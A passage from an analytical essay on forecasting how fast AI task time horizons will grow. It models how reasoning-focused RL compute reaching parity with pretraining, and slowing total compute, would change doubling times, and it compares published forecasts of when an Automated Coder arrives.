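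The formula can also imply a smaller slowdown. It assumes that pretraining compute grew fourfold a year during the catch-up, but if OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one base model, its pretraining compute did not grow in that period. Its rate of progress would then have been 3 · a/3 = 1.0a. Resuming pretraining growth after parity would give 0.8a, a fall of only a fifth. For a company in that position, new, larger base models could make up for most of what it loses in RL scaling.

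The formula leaves out better algorithms, so it overstates the speed-up. If 0.6a corresponds to the old seven-month doubling time, 1.6a corresponds to 2.6 months, which is shorter than even METR's lowest estimate of 89 days. Epoch AI's older estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given pretraining error about threefold a year, which adds 0.48a in every period. With that included, the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6 during the catch-up, then rises to 5.9 after parity. If pretraining were frozen, it would lengthen to about 11 months.

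Nesov drew a different conclusion from RL's poor returns. If RL scales worse than pretraining and developers use both at a similar scale, he wrote, RL does not raise the long-run speed of scaling at all. The formula above gives RL a lasting contribution because it adds the two inputs, as if each taught the model something the other could not. Suppose instead that RL is just another way to buy what pretraining buys, and that R units of RL compute are worth k · R^(1/3) units of pretraining compute P:

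S = a · log₁₀(P + k · R^(1/3))

When both inputs grow fourfold, the first term in the bracket grows fourfold and the second only 1.6-fold. RL's share therefore shrinks towards zero, and progress settles at the old rate of 0.6a.

But Nesov also thought that RL environments teach skills that natural text can't, and that this training might eventually take most of the compute budget. That is a reason to add the two inputs. On Ord's figures, then, RL contributes between nothing and 0.2a per year after parity, and the amount probably varies by skill.

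### How much of the speed-up to take back

A forecaster can avoid guessing a and b by starting from the speed-up itself. When RL growth falls from 3 orders of magnitude a year to 0.6, four fifths of whatever RL scaling was adding disappears. Set the old rate of progress to 1, call the fast rate s, and let f be the share of the extra progress that came from RL scaling. Then

post-parity rate = s − 0.8 · f · (s − 1)

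A change from seven months to four makes s equal to 1.75, and a change to 3.5 months makes it 2.

| Share of the extra progress due to RL scaling | Doubling time after parity, if it was 4 months | If it was 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 25% | 4.4 months | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 4.8 months | 4.4 months |
| 75% | 5.4 months | 5.0 months |
| All | 6.1 months | 5.8 months |

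Even the bottom row does not return the trend to seven months. That would require a further assumption, such as Nesov's view that RL adds nothing in the long run, or slower growth in total compute.

The right value of f is unknown. It may be below 100%, because some fits put the start of the speed-up before the first reasoning model, though such fits can place it too early. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* resampled METR's data, and 95% of the estimated start dates fell before mid-May 2024.

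The share should also include any other source of progress that is about to reach a similar limit. If part of the extra progress came from spending more on each answer, that part will slow too. A forecaster who thinks RL compute explains half of the speed-up and inference spending another quarter should use the 75% row for the years after both have slowed.

### If total compute slows as well

All of these figures are based on fourfold growth in total compute. Nesov calculated in 2025 that a leading training system cost about $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026 and, on the same path, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. A 2,000-fold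 increase in compute, which takes six years at the current pace, would then take 22 years.

His more recent estimate is of a milder slowdown, with training compute growing nearly threefold a year to 2031, or 0.46 orders of magnitude a year. In the two-input formula with Ord's figures, progress after parity would then be 0.46a + 0.15a = 0.61a, almost the same as the rate before RL. A modest slowdown in the growth of total compute is therefore enough to cancel the gain from adding RL as a second input.

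Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out a stronger link between compute and progress. They assumed that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E. Improvements get harder to find, so algorithmic efficiency ends up growing in proportion to the growth of E. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. It follows that

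growth rate of Y = c · growth rate of (E + C)

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. In the two-input formula, algorithms would have carried on regardless.

They tested one implication on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ mainly in compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with some flattening at the top. They did not consider this evidence decisive. Including researchers as an input alongside compute changes the forecast little, since halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%.

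One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, and models would complete week-long tasks seven years behind the extrapolated date instead of two.

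The equation doesn't explain why time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 even though total compute growth did not speed up. It has to treat the extra growth as a temporary burst of algorithmic progress. Applying it from today's higher level therefore means assuming that the 2024–2025 gains were a one-time catch-up and that compute growth will slow. The equation also assumes there will be no runaway in which AI labour replaces compute as the source of better algorithms, so it isn't evidence against one.

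### What the choice does to dates

Kwa and colleagues pointed out that long forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting level. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours instead of 16, the forecast date for any target would move earlier by one doubling time, which is four or seven months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would cut the whole wait by 43%.

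The table starts from 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A working month (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year (2,000 hours) is 7.

| Assumption | Doubling time | One-month task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further acceleration | 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 12 months | 21 months |
| Fast trend continues | 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
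| Fast for one more year, then the old rate | 4 months, then 7 | 15 months | 40 months |
| Between the old rate and the new | 5.5 months | 19 months | 38 months |
| Old rate from now on | 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |
| Below the old rate | 11 months | 37 months | 77 months |

A slowdown that begins a year from the start hardly affects the date for month-long tasks, because three of the 3.4 doublings needed will have happened by then. It delays year-long tasks by a year. Forecasters can therefore largely ignore parity when predicting the next twelve months, but it is one of the main uncertainties in longer forecasts. The dates in the table for year-long tasks range from January 2028 to September 2032.

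The starting level still matters a little. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1's 39 minutes at the old rate and projected month-long tasks in autumn 2029, 4.8 years after o1. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview at the same rate gives spring 2028. So even if progress returns to the old rate, the fast period moves the forecast forward by a year and a half.

### What published forecasts assume about RL

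Few published forecasts contain an explicit assumption about RL compute.

| Forecast | Rate | Treatment of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues (2025) | 218-day doubling time | None in the extrapolation |
| Redwood Research (August 2025) | 170-day doubling time | Allows for a one-time bump around o3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (November 2025) | Proportional to total research compute | None |
| LessWrong post on the two-year gain (early 2026) | 3.5 months, back to 7 in 2027 | Slowdown once RL is a sizeable share of compute |
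| Ge and colleagues (February 2026) | Levels off after mid-2026 | Reasoning gains follow their own S-curve over time |
| AI Futures Project (April 2026) | 4 to 4.5 months at present | No separate term |
| AI Futures Project (later in 2026) | 15 ECI points a year at present | No separate term |

Ge and colleagues come closest to modelling the catch-up, although their curves depend on release dates and not on compute. They treated the time horizon as a product:

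h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the strength of the base model, R is the strength of its reasoning, and the γs are constants. B and R each follow an S-curve. When these curves are fitted to 15 record-setting models up to November 2025, the base curve starts to flatten in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. A single S-curve fitted to the same data passes its steepest point in June 2025.

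Later results contradict those numbers. An S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling. The record in the summer of 2025 was GPT-5's 137 minutes, so the single curve implies a ceiling of no more than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. The two-part curve stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, but by then Mythos Preview was about a year ahead of a trend that starts at GPT-5 and doubles every seven months. Ge and colleagues did say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

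Their mathematical result holds up better. They proved that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the one before, grows exponentially at first, then by shrinking percentages as the components level off one by one, and stops growing once the final one has leveled off. This is Greenblatt's account of successive advances, but with a fixed number of them.

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts of when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The shorter doubling times were one reason. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

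These forecasts account for RL only in their estimate of the present doubling time. A reader of the earlier version objected that laboratories might be scaling up methods from a very low base. One author replied that his uncertainty about the doubling time covered this, since his median of 5.5 months was slower than the recent trend. The April update shortened the doubling times, which removed most of that allowance, although nobody had shown by then that RL scaling could continue past parity.

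In its next update, the project added two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates how the leading developer's revenue rises with the ECI. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If parity lengthened the doubling time in the same proportion as a move from four months to seven, it would take 37 months. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, it would take 44 months even without a slowdown.

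All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But they are not independent on the question of parity, because each one extrapolates a growth rate from the fast period. In the full model, growth can slow in later years as compute and human labour grow more slowly, which AI Futures Project staff gave as a reason for its long tail of late dates. Research can also speed up as AI takes over more of the work. However, the model's ECI depends on a single quantity, effective compute, and the forecasters call the idea of one such number "increasingly fraught".

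Another assumption in the time-horizon version matters even more than RL. The forecasters think each doubling of the horizon may take less extra effective compute than the one before. A reader who switched this off in the December 2025 version, so that horizons grew at a constant rate with effective compute, got a forecast of no Automated Coder until 2042.

These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. To estimate when something will happen, rather than how soon it could, a reader has to account separately for regulation and voluntary pauses.

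### Weighting the cases

The right mix of assumptions depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Forecasts for the next year should put most of their weight on the four-month rate, because the fast trend had not visibly broken by mid-2026 and forecasters who expected a slowdown have repeatedly predicted too little progress.

Forecasts looking two to three years ahead should give the most weight to a rate between the old and the new, because it covers every case in which only part of the speed-up was temporary. The four-month and seven-month rates both remain quite possible. Four months is more likely if developers keep finding advances as large as RL, and six or seven is more likely if RL and longer answers explain nearly all of the speed-up.

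From about 2029, growth in total compute probably matters more than parity. Forecasters looking that far ahead should state their assumptions about budgets and give significant weight to progress slower than the old rate. All forecasts more than a year ahead should also include the possibility of further acceleration, though the strongest evidence for it comes from one company's internal data.

Forecasters should avoid counting the same cause of progress twice. The AI Futures Project found this kind of error in its own model, which treated the present rate of progress as if humans were achieving it without AI help. The model then added AI help for later years, which made its forecast too fast. RL scaling raises the same problem. A trend extrapolated from 2025 already includes a year of thousandfold RL growth, so forecasters have to remove some of that growth before adding new sources of progress.

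It also helps to keep the cases separate instead of averaging them into one forecast. After 28 months, the fast trend gives a horizon of 2,000 hours and the old one gives 256. Their average, 1,128 hours, describes neither case well and comes almost entirely from the fast one.

Even when a forecast separates the cases, its median can be misleadingly precise. As an invented example, a forecast of when AI will manage year-long tasks might put 10% on acceleration, 30% on a doubling time of four months, 35% on 5.5 months, 15% on seven and 10% on 11. The median wait is then 38 months. Moving 15 points from the 5.5-month case to the four-month case cuts the median to 28 months, but the average only falls from 39 to 37. Nobody can defend weights to within 15 points on present evidence, so a forecast should give its weights and the full range of dates as well as any single figure.
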